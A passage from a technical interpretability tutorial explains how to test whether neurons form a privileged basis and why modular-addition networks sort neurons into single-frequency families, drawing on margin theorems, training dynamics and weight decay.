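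For a task that needs 50 used neurons, the theorem guarantees a match for half of a 100-neuron layer but only 5% of a 1,000-neuron layer, which is consistent with the imperfect matches in very wide networks. The theorem does not apply to the two-neuron classifier with features on the diagonals because neither of its neurons counts as used. In transformers, the theory covers the MLP and attention branches but not the residual stream. Real networks meet the conditions only approximately, and Yamins and Nayebi prove weaker versions of the theorem for that case.

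### Training and the activation function

Two conference studies from 2025 examined why some axes become special. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) used image models to predict one person's brain scans. They fitted a regression from a layer's coordinates to the scans, kept the coordinates with the largest coefficients and fitted again. Rotating the layer doesn't change the prediction when the regression uses every coordinate, but when it uses only a few, the prediction loses less accuracy if the useful information is concentrated on those axes. They compared the model's own axes with random rotations and principal components.

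In many models, the model's own axes scored higher than random ones. These included vision transformers measured at their layer outputs, where there is no activation function. In some of these transformers, the model's axes scored as high as principal components. The same transformer architecture showed more concentration after self-supervised training or training on image captions than after ordinary classification training. Robinson and Bonner suggest that optimisers that treat each weight separately could be responsible, as with the outlier coordinates of language models. Their score does not measure whether a coordinate has one meaning. A few very large coordinates could produce the same result, so the result doesn't contradict what Godfrey and colleagues found in layers without ReLU.

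In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers with objectives that rewarded either a high or a low soft matching score with a reference network. At every layer they tested, the networks rewarded for a high score classified images more accurately, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. The researchers take this as support for the idea that activation functions make certain axes useful, but they did not vary the activation function. A low soft matching score can also mean that a network represents different information, so rewarding a low score may have pushed networks away from useful features as well as useful axes.

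### Comparing neurons with learned directions

Neurons can beat random directions and still be worse than directions learned from the data. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) tested this with 481 online participants. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit, nine contrasting images and two new images. They had to pick the new image that belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each participant completed 40 trials, all with neurons or all with learned directions.

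The team chose 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and approximated the layer's activations on those images as sums of ten learned directions, using no negative numbers. They kept the direction that was most often strongest across those images.

| Network | Contrasting images | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
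|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Lowest activations | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Low activations, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Low activations, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second experiment addressed a flaw in the first. If the contrasting images all show monkeys and the strongly activating ones don't, a participant can succeed by ruling out monkeys, without recognising the pattern. Colin and colleagues therefore matched the categories, though they say this only partly solved the problem. Participants found learned directions easier than neurons in all three experiments, and easier still in deeper layers. The comparison between networks also depended on the unit, with ResNet-50 ahead of VGG16 on learned directions but not significantly different on neurons.

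The study didn't test random directions, so it shows that some directions are better units than neurons, but not whether neurons are better than random ones. Like the 2013 study, it relied on strongly activating images. AlexNet's neurons did better than random rotations in the dissection test, but *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that they do worse than principal components.

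### How to run the test

1. Choose a score that covers weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest. For images, this can be IoU. For text, it can be how well a written description predicts activations on new passages. In modular addition, it can be the share of a neuron's variation that comes from its best single frequency. If a network has five equally strong frequency families, a random direction gets on average a fifth of its variation from each, while a clean neuron gets nearly all of it from one.
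2. Build the baseline by applying a random rotation to the recorded activations, after the activation function. Use the same inputs for both sets. Set thresholds by rank, such as the top 0.5%, because rotated activations have a different range from the originals. If people or a language model do the scoring, don't tell them which units are neurons.
3. Score as many directions as neurons. This matters most when counting distinct concepts, since Bau and colleagues found more of them after widening a layer from 256 to 768 channels. Repeat with several rotations, or take a sample if scoring is expensive. With 100 neurons and 100 directions, success rates of 60% and 45% differ by about two standard errors, which is only just convincing. With 30 of each, the same gap could easily be chance.
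4. Add a set of learned directions, such as principal components or the directions of a sparse autoencoder, and score them on inputs that played no part in learning them.

If neurons score clearly higher than every random rotation, and their lead shrinks gradually under partial rotations, this is evidence for the neuron basis. If neurons and random directions score equally well, the neuron basis is not privileged, however convincing the individual examples look. If neurons beat random directions but lose to learned ones, features only partly align with the neuron axes, and the learned directions are worth using only if the improvement justifies training and checking a second set of units. If all the scores are near zero, the test provides little evidence about the axes, because the score may not cover the concepts that the layer represents.

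## Sort neurons into families, worked on modular addition

To score a neuron, a researcher needs a list of candidate features. In modular addition with odd p, waves of frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2 form a complete list, because any function of a number from 0 to p − 1 is a constant plus a sum of these waves. A researcher can therefore assign every neuron to its strongest wave, then test whether the resulting families account for the network's answers.

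### The procedure

1. Write the neuron's input weights as a function of the input number. If each number has its own input unit, the neuron has p weights for a and p for b. If the network first turns numbers into learned vectors, multiply each vector by the neuron's weights. Either way there is one value u[x] for each number x.
2. Apply the discrete Fourier transform, which measures how much of each wave the weights contain. For each frequency k, compute C = Σ u[x] cos(2πkx/p) and S = Σ u[x] sin(2πkx/p). The power at frequency k is C² + S², and the phase is the angle whose cosine and sine are proportional to C and −S. If a and b have different weights, add their powers, as Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) do in *Grokking Can Be Steered*.
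3. Divide the largest power by the sum of the powers at all frequencies above zero. This is the share of variance in the strongest frequency. If it passes a threshold such as 85%, assign the neuron to that frequency. Otherwise leave it unsorted.
4. Do the same with the output weights, which give one value for each candidate answer c. In a transformer, these come from multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores. The strongest frequency should be the same as for the input weights.
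5. Replace each sorted neuron's values with the best-fitting ideal wave, and measure how much worse the network gets.
6. Remove one family or frequency at a time, and compare the damage with that from removing others at random.

Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full trip around the clock, so their variances add. If a neuron's weights are a wave of height 2 at frequency 1 plus a wave of height 0.5 at frequency 2, the variances are in the ratio 4 to 0.25, so frequency 1 accounts for 94% of the total variance.

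The threshold should depend on p, because the strongest frequency gets more than an even share of the variance by chance. In independent random weights, that share is about 8% when p = 113, but about 61% when p = 7, where there are only three frequencies.

Adding the squares of C and S also makes the score independent of phase. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) instead scores a neuron by its correlation with the sine or the cosine, whichever is larger, so a wave with a phase halfway between the two loses 29% of its score. The clusters were still clear in that study. In a network of 512 neurons trained with a norm penalty, about ten neurons followed each of 48 frequencies.

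Step 4 should include the size of the output weights. In a typical network that Sager and colleagues trained, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first layer had output weights less than a tenth as large as the layer's average. Without this check, these neurons can end up in a family like any other neuron.

### Families in trained networks

The first three steps have to change for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, because its attention depends on the input and so a neuron has no fixed weight for each number. They instead took each neuron's activations on all input pairs and fitted them with waves of a single frequency in a and b and the products of those waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. They grouped these neurons by frequency and found that each group's output weights contained almost only that group's frequency.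 The family at frequency 14, for example, has 44 neurons.

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) simplified the transformer by fixing its attention, so that every neuron received the average of a signal from *a* and a signal from *b*. With p = 59 and 512 neurons, the families were even cleaner. For most neurons, one frequency accounted for over 96% of the variance in the pre-activations and over 98% in the output weights. The network used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase.

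They then trained 150 more networks from different random starts. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input weights had the same strongest frequency as its output weights, excluding neurons whose largest component was a constant. Another 27 networks had fewer than ten neurons with mismatched frequencies, and the remaining 24 had ten or more. Networks with the same design and task can therefore differ in how cleanly their neurons sort into families.

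*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* studies networks without attention. Its main example has one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons and is trained on all 529 input pairs for p = 23. Every neuron has a single frequency and a doubled output phase, and each of the 11 possible frequencies has a family. Within a family, the phases spread around the whole circle and the weights have similar amplitudes. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports single-frequency neurons with matching phases in a generalised version of the task, where each frequency is a list of numbers.

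The number of families depends on the network's design. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that fully connected networks with one hidden layer learn every frequency if each number has its own input unit. With either a second hidden layer or learned vectors for the numbers, networks learn only a handful of frequencies, and that count grows with the logarithm of p. The researchers don't know why. The networks above fit this pattern, since the one with all 11 frequencies has neither a second hidden layer nor learned vectors, while the two transformers, with five and four frequencies, have learned vectors.

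### Test whether the families produce the answers

A frequency can explain 96% of a neuron's variance and still miss something important in the other 4%. The replacement test in step 5 checks for this. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of all 433 sorted neurons with the fitted waves, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. When they then kept only the parts of the waves that depend on the sum a + b, the loss fell by 77%, so the discarded parts had been making the answers slightly worse. They left the other 79 neurons unchanged, so the test does not show what those neurons contribute.

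In fully connected networks with one to four hidden layers, McCracken and colleagues replaced every neuron with a fit to its pre-activations. The fit was a wave of a single frequency in the first layer and a sum of waves at the first layer's frequencies in later layers. Under many training settings, the networks kept 100% accuracy after the replacement. Single-frequency families therefore fully describe the first layer in those networks, but not necessarily the deeper layers, where one neuron can combine several frequencies.

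Nanda and colleagues also tested the network by deleting frequencies from its final scores. Deleting any of the five main frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting any of the other 51 did no harm. They then trained four more networks from different random starts. Deleting all of a network's main frequencies raised its loss to between 6.5 and 11, compared with 4.7 for guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

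Removing any part of a network usually does some damage, so Sager and colleagues added a random control. With p = 31, they filtered the input weights of a network with two hidden layers, ranking its 15 frequencies by total power in the first layer. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, averaged over five networks.

| Number of frequencies | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strongest | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% |
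| Keep only random ones | 10% | 21% | 40% | 58% | 76% |
| Remove the strongest | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Remove random ones | 94% | 83% | 62% | 44% | 27% |

Removing the four strongest frequencies lowers accuracy to 44%, but removing four at random lowers it to 83%. Only the 39-point difference is evidence that the strongest frequencies matter more than the rest.

Both teams removed frequencies rather than neurons. Unsorted neurons can contribute to a frequency, so deleting frequency 14 from the scores also deletes any contribution they make to it. Setting the 44 neurons of that family to their average activations would test the family as a unit more directly.

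### Why a family needs several neurons

Whatever a and b are, a neuron adds a multiple of the same p output weights to the scores of the p candidate answers. With ReLU or a squaring activation, this multiple is never negative, so the neuron adds most to the same candidate whenever it is active. Only several neurons together can make the highest-scoring candidate change with a + b.

The algebra is simplest if the activation function squares its input, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* uses this case for its analysis. Write ω for 2πk/p. Suppose a neuron has input weights cos(ωx + φ) for both numbers and output weights cos(ωc + 2φ), with the doubled phase seen in trained networks. Its contribution to the score of candidate c, which the paper treats as a vote, follows in three steps:

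1. The pre-activation is cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ), which equals 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ).
2. Squaring it gives 2D · [1 + cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ)], where D = cos²(ω(a − b)/2).
3. Multiplying by the output weight gives the vote:

D · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the signal. It peaks when c is the correct answer and does not depend on φ. The other two terms are errors, and both change with the phase. D is the same for every neuron in the family.

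Adding neurons with different phases leaves the signal intact, while the errors can cancel. Cosines sum to zero if their angles are evenly spaced around the circle. If three neurons have phases of 0°, 120° and 240°, doubling the phases gives 0°, 240° and 120° (after removing full turns), and multiplying them by four gives 0°, 120° and 240°. Both sets are evenly spaced, so both errors vanish.

Four neurons with phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° do worse. The doubled phases are 0°, 180°, 0° and 180°, so the first error cancels. But multiplying the phases by four gives whole turns, so the second error is the same for all four neurons and adds up. Five or more evenly spaced phases cancel both errors again.

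For example, let p = 7, a = 2, b = 3 and k = 1, so the correct answer is 5. D is 0.81 and multiplies every entry equally, so the table leaves it out.

| Candidate c | Phase 0° | Phase 120° | Phase 240° | Sum of these three | Sum of four, 90° apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 | −0.27 | −1.96 | −0.67 | −1.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.20 | −3.87 | −2.70 | −1.11 |
| 2 | −0.35 | 0.51 | −2.87 | −2.70 | 0.40 |
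| 3 | −1.40 | 0.44 | 0.29 | −0.67 | 1.60 |
| 4 | −1.40 | 0.04 | 3.23 | 1.87 | 1.60 |
| 5 | −0.35 | −0.39 | 3.74 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.97 | −0.53 | 1.43 | 1.87 | −1.11 |

The neuron with phase 0° adds most to candidate 0 for any a and b. The three neurons together give exactly three times the signal, with the peak at 5. The four neurons produce a tie between 3 and 4, which are both wrong.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also tests the effect of phases in networks built by hand, with 128 neurons and every frequency present. When the phases covered only 72° of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from guessing evenly among 23 answers. When they covered the full circle, it was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. However, phases covering 216° gave a lower loss than phases covering 288°. The two error terms depend on 2φ and 4φ, so they already cancel when the phases fill half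 a circle. That probably explains the lower loss at 216°, which is closer to half a circle than 288° is.

Adding neurons to the same family does not remove the factor D. For p = 7 and k = 1, D is only 0.05 when a and b are 3 apart, so the family contributes almost nothing. At frequency 2, D is 0.81 for the same inputs, so a second family can compensate. If every frequency has an equally large family whose errors cancel, the scores are proportional to −1 for most candidates, with p/2 added for the correct answer and p/4 added for each of the false peaks, 2a and 2b. When p = 23 and a and b differ, these values are 10.5 for the correct answer, 4.75 for each false peak and −1 for all other candidates. In the hand-built networks, spreading the same 128 neurons over more frequencies reduced the loss from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.03 with four, and to almost nothing with all 11.

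### A ReLU family as numerical integration

Trained networks usually have ReLU neurons, for which the sum over phases is less tidy. Yip and colleagues compare it to estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands, and the size of its weights determines how wide it is. The height is the neuron's activation times its output wave. With more and more neurons, the sum approaches an integral over all phases:

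∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the signal, with no error terms.

Substituting θ = φ + ω(a + b)/2 shows where the factor ⅔ comes from. The integral covers a full circle, so its starting point does not matter. The output wave becomes cos(2θ − δ), which equals cos 2θ cos δ + sin 2θ sin δ, where δ = ω(a + b − c). The sin 2θ term integrates to zero because ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ. ReLU also removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, which leaves cos δ times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is ⅔.

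The formula leaves out the factor cos(ω(a − b)/2) from the pre-activation. The factor's absolute value factors out of the ReLU and scales the whole family equally. If the factor is negative, the neurons on the opposite half of the circle are active instead, and the integral is the same.

In the network with p = 59, the sums differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the family. The phases at frequency 12 were 0.054 radians (about 3°) apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The gaps between randomly drawn phases would also have a standard deviation about as large as their mean. So the phases are not evenly spaced, and the errors stay small because there are many neurons. Yip and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. This limit was between 48% and 70%, far above the true error but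 below 100%, where the guarantee would be worthless.

The account fits many of the other networks, but not all. In 100 networks, the frequencies matched for every neuron. The doubling of phases held closely at all main frequencies in 78 of those networks, and the error was below 10% in 82% of the families across all 100. The other 51 networks failed the frequency check, and the researchers left them out of these later tests.

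Nobody has worked out how many ReLU neurons a frequency needs. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound on the number of frequencies but leave this as an open problem. Three neurons are no longer enough for exact cancellation, because ReLU adds an error that depends on 3φ. Tripling 0°, 120° and 240° gives whole numbers of turns, so the error does not cancel.

The small remainder in each neuron also has a function, so sorting neurons by their strongest frequency and treating the rest as noise would miss part of the computation. In about 84% of the neurons across Yip and colleagues' networks, the second-strongest frequency is twice the strongest. A neuron at frequency 12 has a weaker wave at 24, and one at 22 has a weaker wave at 15, because 44 and 15 give the same cosine when p = 59. This second wave adds a term proportional to −cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c)). When cos(ω(a − b)) is close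 to −1, the family's main contribution is close to zero, and the extra term raises the score of the correct answer.

### Swapping the activation function

The derivation with squares is of little use unless ReLU networks work the same way. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tests this by training the p = 23 network with ReLU, then replacing ReLU with another function without retraining.

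| Function used after training | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% |
| Absolute value of x | 0.000 | 100% |
| x² | 0.000 | 100% |
| x⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| x⁸ | 0.051 | 100% |
| eˣ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
| x | 4.246 | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.891 | 3.6% |

Guessing would be right 4.3% of the time, so the network fails the task completely with x or x³ as its activation function. Success depends on whether the activation function has an even part. A function is even if it gives the same value for x and −x, like x², and odd if changing the sign of x changes the sign of the result, like x³. ReLU is the sum of an even part, ½|x|, and an odd part, ½x, and eˣ also has both.

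Only the even part of the activation function matters because the phases in each family spread around the whole circle, giving each neuron an approximate partner half a turn away. Adding 180° to the input phase reverses the sign of the pre-activation. It also adds a full turn to the doubled output phase, so the output weights stay the same. The odd parts of the two activations therefore cancel in the scores, while the even parts add up. Since x and x³ have no even part, their contributions to the scores cancel almost completely.

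The cancellation assumes neurons with a single frequency. In the transformer with p = 59, the weaker second waves let the odd half of ReLU contribute slightly to the scores. Yip and colleagues conclude that this contribution helps when a family's main signal is weak, but that the absolute-value half could solve the task without it.

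## Predict whether each neuron will settle on one frequency

A network can add on a clock without using waves at all. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, build one that works by rote, with two neurons for every pair of inputs. Take the pair (4, 5) with p = 7, whose answer is 2. Both neurons have an input weight of 1 for a first number of 4. For a second number of 5, one neuron has a weight of 1 and the other −1. Their output weights for the answer 2 are ¼ and −¼, and all their other weights are zero. With an activation function that squares its input, the two neurons together add

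((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 = xy

to the score of 2, where x is 1 if the first number is 4 and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if the second number is 5 and 0 otherwise. The score therefore rises for this pair and no other. With 2p² such neurons the network is always right, and every neuron's weights contain all frequencies in equal amounts.

Trained networks don't end up like this, so something besides accuracy must favour waves. Some researchers compare finished networks to find which correct solution is best, while others track the weights during training to see which frequencies grow.

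### A solution written down by hand

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives weights that solve the task with one frequency per neuron. A neuron with frequency k has input weights cos(ωa + φ₁) for the first number and cos(ωb + φ₂) for the second, and output weights cos(ωc + φ₃), where ω = 2πk/p. The only condition is φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. When both numbers share the same weights, the output phase is therefore twice the shared input phase, as seen in trained networks. Gromov uses all frequencies and draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random, so the errors of different neurons cancel only partly, and accuracy improves as the network gets wider.

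He then trained networks on the same task. In each neuron, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ ended up close to zero with plain gradient descent, and closer still with AdamW, a version of Adam that adds weight decay. The trained networks also needed fewer neurons than the formula, because training adjusts the phases so that errors cancel better than with random phases.

The formula also covers tasks such as a² + b² modulo p. The input weights are then waves over a², of the form cos(ωa² + φ₁). A Fourier transform over a rather than a² would spread such a neuron's power over many frequencies, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the neuron had not settled on one. Gromov's networks also learned multiplication, but he found no formula for those weights.

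### Which network has the largest margin

The hand-written weights show that single-frequency neurons are enough, but the rote network is correct too. Morwani and colleagues compare solutions by their margin. For one input pair, this is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The network's margin is the smallest value over all p² pairs. Since larger weights give larger scores, the comparison is only fair between networks with the same total weight, which they measure with the L₂,₃ norm:

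‖θ‖₂,₃ = (‖θ₁‖³ + ‖θ₂‖³ + … + ‖θₘ‖³)^(1/3).

Here m is the number of neurons, and ‖θᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of all weights into and out of neuron i.

Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, a squaring activation, no biases and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, where p is a prime above 2. With the norm fixed at 1, the largest possible margin is √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)). Any network that reaches it has two properties:

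- Each neuron's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer are waves of the same frequency and height, with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The required width is eight neurons per frequency, or 448 neurons for p = 113.

The proof starts from an easier quantity, the average margin, which compares the correct score with the average wrong score over all pairs. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so a neuron's average margin is a sum with one term per frequency. If the phases match, each term is proportional to the product of three wave heights, one for each set of weights. But the norm limits the sum of the squared heights. If a neuron divides its weight equally among n frequencies, every height shrinks by a factor of √n and every product by n√n. The n products then add up to 1/√n of the margin from a single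 frequency, which is 71% for two frequencies and 30% for all 11 frequencies at p = 23.

This explains why a neuron should have one frequency, but the network should have all of them for a different reason. The smallest margin equals the average only if all wrong answers tie on every input pair. They tie when every frequency is present, because the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over all frequencies is −½ for every wrong answer c. If a frequency is missing, some wrong answers score higher than others.

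The cubes in the norm let the proof mix neurons of every frequency. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its contribution to the norm's sum by eight. The output grows by this factor because the input weights are squared and then multiplied by the output weights. Dividing the same total among more or fewer neurons therefore leaves the average margin unchanged. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares instead, so the theorem does not cover it.

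The rote network does badly by this standard. Even after rescaling its weights as favourably as possible, the best margin is about 3.5 times larger than the rote network's at p = 23 and 6 times larger at p = 71.

Morwani and colleagues use an earlier theorem to connect large margins to training. When training includes a very small penalty on the norm, the weights with the lowest possible total loss have close to the largest margin. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find those weights, so they tested this with 500 neurons and p = 71. With a squaring activation and an L₂,₃ penalty, the strongest frequency held almost exactly 100% of the power in every neuron's input weights. With ReLU and the ordinary penalty, which the theorem does not cover, the typical share was about 90%. Both networks used all frequencies about equally often.

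Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extend the theorem to sums of n numbers. The activation function becomes xⁿ, the norm L₂,ₙ₊₁, and the required width 2²ⁿ⁻²(p − 1). This width quadruples with each added number, although they say a smaller width may be enough. They trained a network of exactly this width, 2,944 neurons, to add four numbers modulo 47. Nearly all the power in each neuron's input weights went to one frequency, and the neurons covered all frequencies almost evenly. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) also reports periodic neurons for sums of four numbers, in a network of 5,000 neurons with p = 11 and strong weight decay. In the generalised task of *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, the neurons also use all frequencies about equally often.

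The prediction about individual neurons holds more widely than the one about the whole network. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, more than the 448 the theorem requires, but it uses only five frequencies. The theorem doesn't cover this transformer because it has attention and learned number vectors.

### A competition inside each neuron

A neuron with random initial weights starts with every frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* derives from the training process how it loses all but one, which the margin theorem doesn't cover. The network has one hidden layer, a squaring activation and the same input weights for both numbers. It starts from small random weights and trains on all p² pairs by gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

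In one neuron, let α be the height of the frequency-k wave in the input weights and φ its phase, and let β and ψ be the height and phase in the output weights. The phase mismatch is Δ = 2φ − ψ, which is zero when the output phase is exactly double the input phase. While the weights are small, these quantities change at the following rates, where a prime means change per unit of training time:

- α′ = 2pαβ cos Δ
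- β′ = pα² cos Δ
- Δ′ = −p(4β + α²/β) sin Δ

The paper's summary of these equations has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the separate equations for φ and ψ and the proof in the appendix have a plus. The mismatch moves towards zero with either sign.

Each frequency has its own three equations, which involve no other frequency or neuron. Neurons don't affect each other because the weights are small. All scores are then close to zero, so the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p, whatever any single neuron contributes. The gradient raises the correct answer's score and lowers all scores by an equal small amount. This amounts to increasing the average margin from Morwani and colleagues' proof, and that margin is a sum over neurons.

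Frequencies within a neuron don't affect each other because the average margin is also a sum over frequencies. Each term is proportional to α²β cos Δ and involves only one frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly separate equations for the frequencies from the statistics of the training data. In modular addition, these statistics take the form of shifts around the clock, which change a wave's phase but not its frequency.

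According to the equations, a frequency grows if its mismatch is below 90° and shrinks if it is above. The mismatch also falls over time, and it falls faster when the waves are taller. If α and β start out equal and β grows by a factor R, sin Δ shrinks by a factor R(2R² − 1). When β has doubled, sin Δ is 14 times smaller, so a mismatch of 60° has fallen to about 3.5°. A frequency that starts at 150° falls behind better-aligned ones, because it loses about 11% of its output height before its mismatch drops below 90° and it begins to grow.

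### How a small lead becomes dominance

Once the phases match, cos Δ is 1. The equations keep α² − 2β² constant, so as both waves grow, α² gets close to 2β². The equation for the output height then becomes

β′ = 2pβ².

This equation is exact if α² = 2β² at the start. Its solution is β(t) = β₀/(1 − 2pβ₀t), where β₀ is the starting height. The height becomes infinite at time 1/(2pβ₀), so a wave that starts taller diverges sooner.

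Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start at heights of 1 and 0.8, in some very small unit. The table shows their heights as the leader approaches its blow-up time. The last column gives the leader's share of their combined power, where power is proportional to height squared.

| Share of the leader's time used | Leader | Follower | Leader's share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.80 | 61% |
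| 50% | 2 | 1.33 | 69% |
| 90% | 10 | 2.86 | 92% |
| 99% | 100 | 3.85 | 99.9% |

The leader's percentage advantage widens because its growth rate relative to its own height, 2pβ, increases as it grows. If both waves grew by the same percentage per unit of time, the leader would stay 25% taller.

In practice, the weights stay finite. The equations stop applying as the scores grow, because the probabilities move away from 1/p, the scores for the correct answers need less correction, and the neurons begin to affect one another. The example shows how a frequency can win the early competition, but not how large its weights will finally be.

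A researcher can predict each neuron's frequency before training by applying a Fourier transform to its starting weights and comparing the heights and mismatches of the frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports that if all frequencies start at the same height κ, the neuron settles with high probability on the one with the smallest mismatch. This takes a time of order log p/(pκ), so it takes longer when κ is smaller. If the starting heights differ, a greater height can make up for a larger mismatch. The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights largely determine which frequency the neuron settles on.

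The same runaway growth occurs between neurons, which makes squaring a poor choice for actual training. Neurons that happen to start well aligned grow so fast that they dominate the output, and the others stop growing before they are useful. ReLU networks, including the paper's main p = 23 example, avoid this.

Other theories of this process differ mainly in which quantities they track. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which neurons that are still dormant maximise a utility function, while active ones minimise a cost function. Tian (2024), in *Composing Global Optimizers to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*, uses a modified squared-error loss that splits into one part per frequency. He tracks the sum, over all neurons, of products of two input waves and one output wave. With very many neurons, a heuristic argument suggests that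 this sum tends to 1 when all three frequencies match and to 0 when they don't. Single-frequency neurons would produce this result, but so could mixed neurons whose contributions cancel, so the result doesn't imply that each neuron settles on one frequency. Tian (2025) divides learning into three stages, in which features form independently before they start to interact. The competition equations describe only the independent formation of features.

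### What weight decay adds

The competition makes one frequency's wave much larger than the others but does not remove them. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed percentage at each step, can remove them. With weight decay of strength λ, the equation for aligned phases becomes β′ = 2pβ² − λβ. A wave whose height β is above λ/(2p) keeps growing, and a shorter one shrinks towards zero.

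The effect is easiest to see in grokking, where a network fits its training examples early but only much later gets new ones right. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* trained a network on 75% of the pairs for p = 23, with a weight decay of 2.0, and found three stages:

1. The network memorised its training pairs. Accuracy on the held-out pairs also rose to about 70%, but only because the network treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike and had seen most of them in the other order. It failed on every pair that it had seen in neither order. By step 2,200, most neurons had begun to favour one frequency but still contained noticeable amounts of others.
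2. The training loss kept pushing the weights up, while weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies. The loss on held-out pairs fell sharply.
3. From about step 10,000, there was little training loss left to reduce, so weight decay dominated. The total size of the weights fell, and accuracy crept up to 100%.

Weight decay is not strictly necessary, though. Gromov trained networks on about half of the pairs by plain gradient descent, with a squared-error loss and no weight decay or other regularisation to discourage memorising. The networks still grokked and ended with periodic weights, which contradicts an earlier blog post's claim that grokking requires regularisation. Gromov found that regularisation and adaptive optimisers such as Adam made grokking happen sooner and with fewer training pairs. The absence of weight decay is therefore a reason to expect slower training and perhaps more leftover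 frequencies, but it does not rule out single-frequency neurons.

### ReLU leaks into multiples of the main frequency

With ReLU activations, even a neuron that starts with a single frequency picks up small amounts of others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tested this by giving every neuron one frequency at the start. After 30,000 steps, a neuron that had started at frequency 1 also had small waves at frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights, and at 2 and 3 in its output weights.

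The gradient explains the pattern. For the output weights, it depends on the neuron's total activation over all pairs with the same sum c, which varies with c as |cos(ωc/2 + φ)|. This curve repeats once per wave of the main frequency, but it has a sharp corner where the cosine changes sign, so building it takes waves at all multiples of the main frequency.

For the input weights, the gradient at number x is proportional to |sin(ωx + φ)| · cos(ωx + ψ − φ). When ωx increases by half a turn, the first factor stays the same and the second changes sign, so the gradient changes sign. The gradient therefore contains only odd multiples of the main frequency, because even multiples complete whole cycles in half a turn and return to the same value.

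Input weights therefore leak only into odd multiples, while output weights leak into all multiples. The paper's formal proposition swaps the two rules, but its derivation and experiment both support the version given here.

At the r-th multiple, the gradient falls roughly as 1/r² compared with the gradient at the main frequency. For matching phases, the formulas give these ratios when p is large:

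| Multiple r | Input weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

These ratios describe a single training step from a perfectly clean neuron, not the finished weights. The 0.60 is large enough that ReLU neurons will probably be visibly less pure than neurons with a squaring activation, which fits the 90% that Morwani and colleagues measured. If a second wave is a third as tall as the main one, it has a ninth of its power, and the main frequency's share of the total is exactly 90%.

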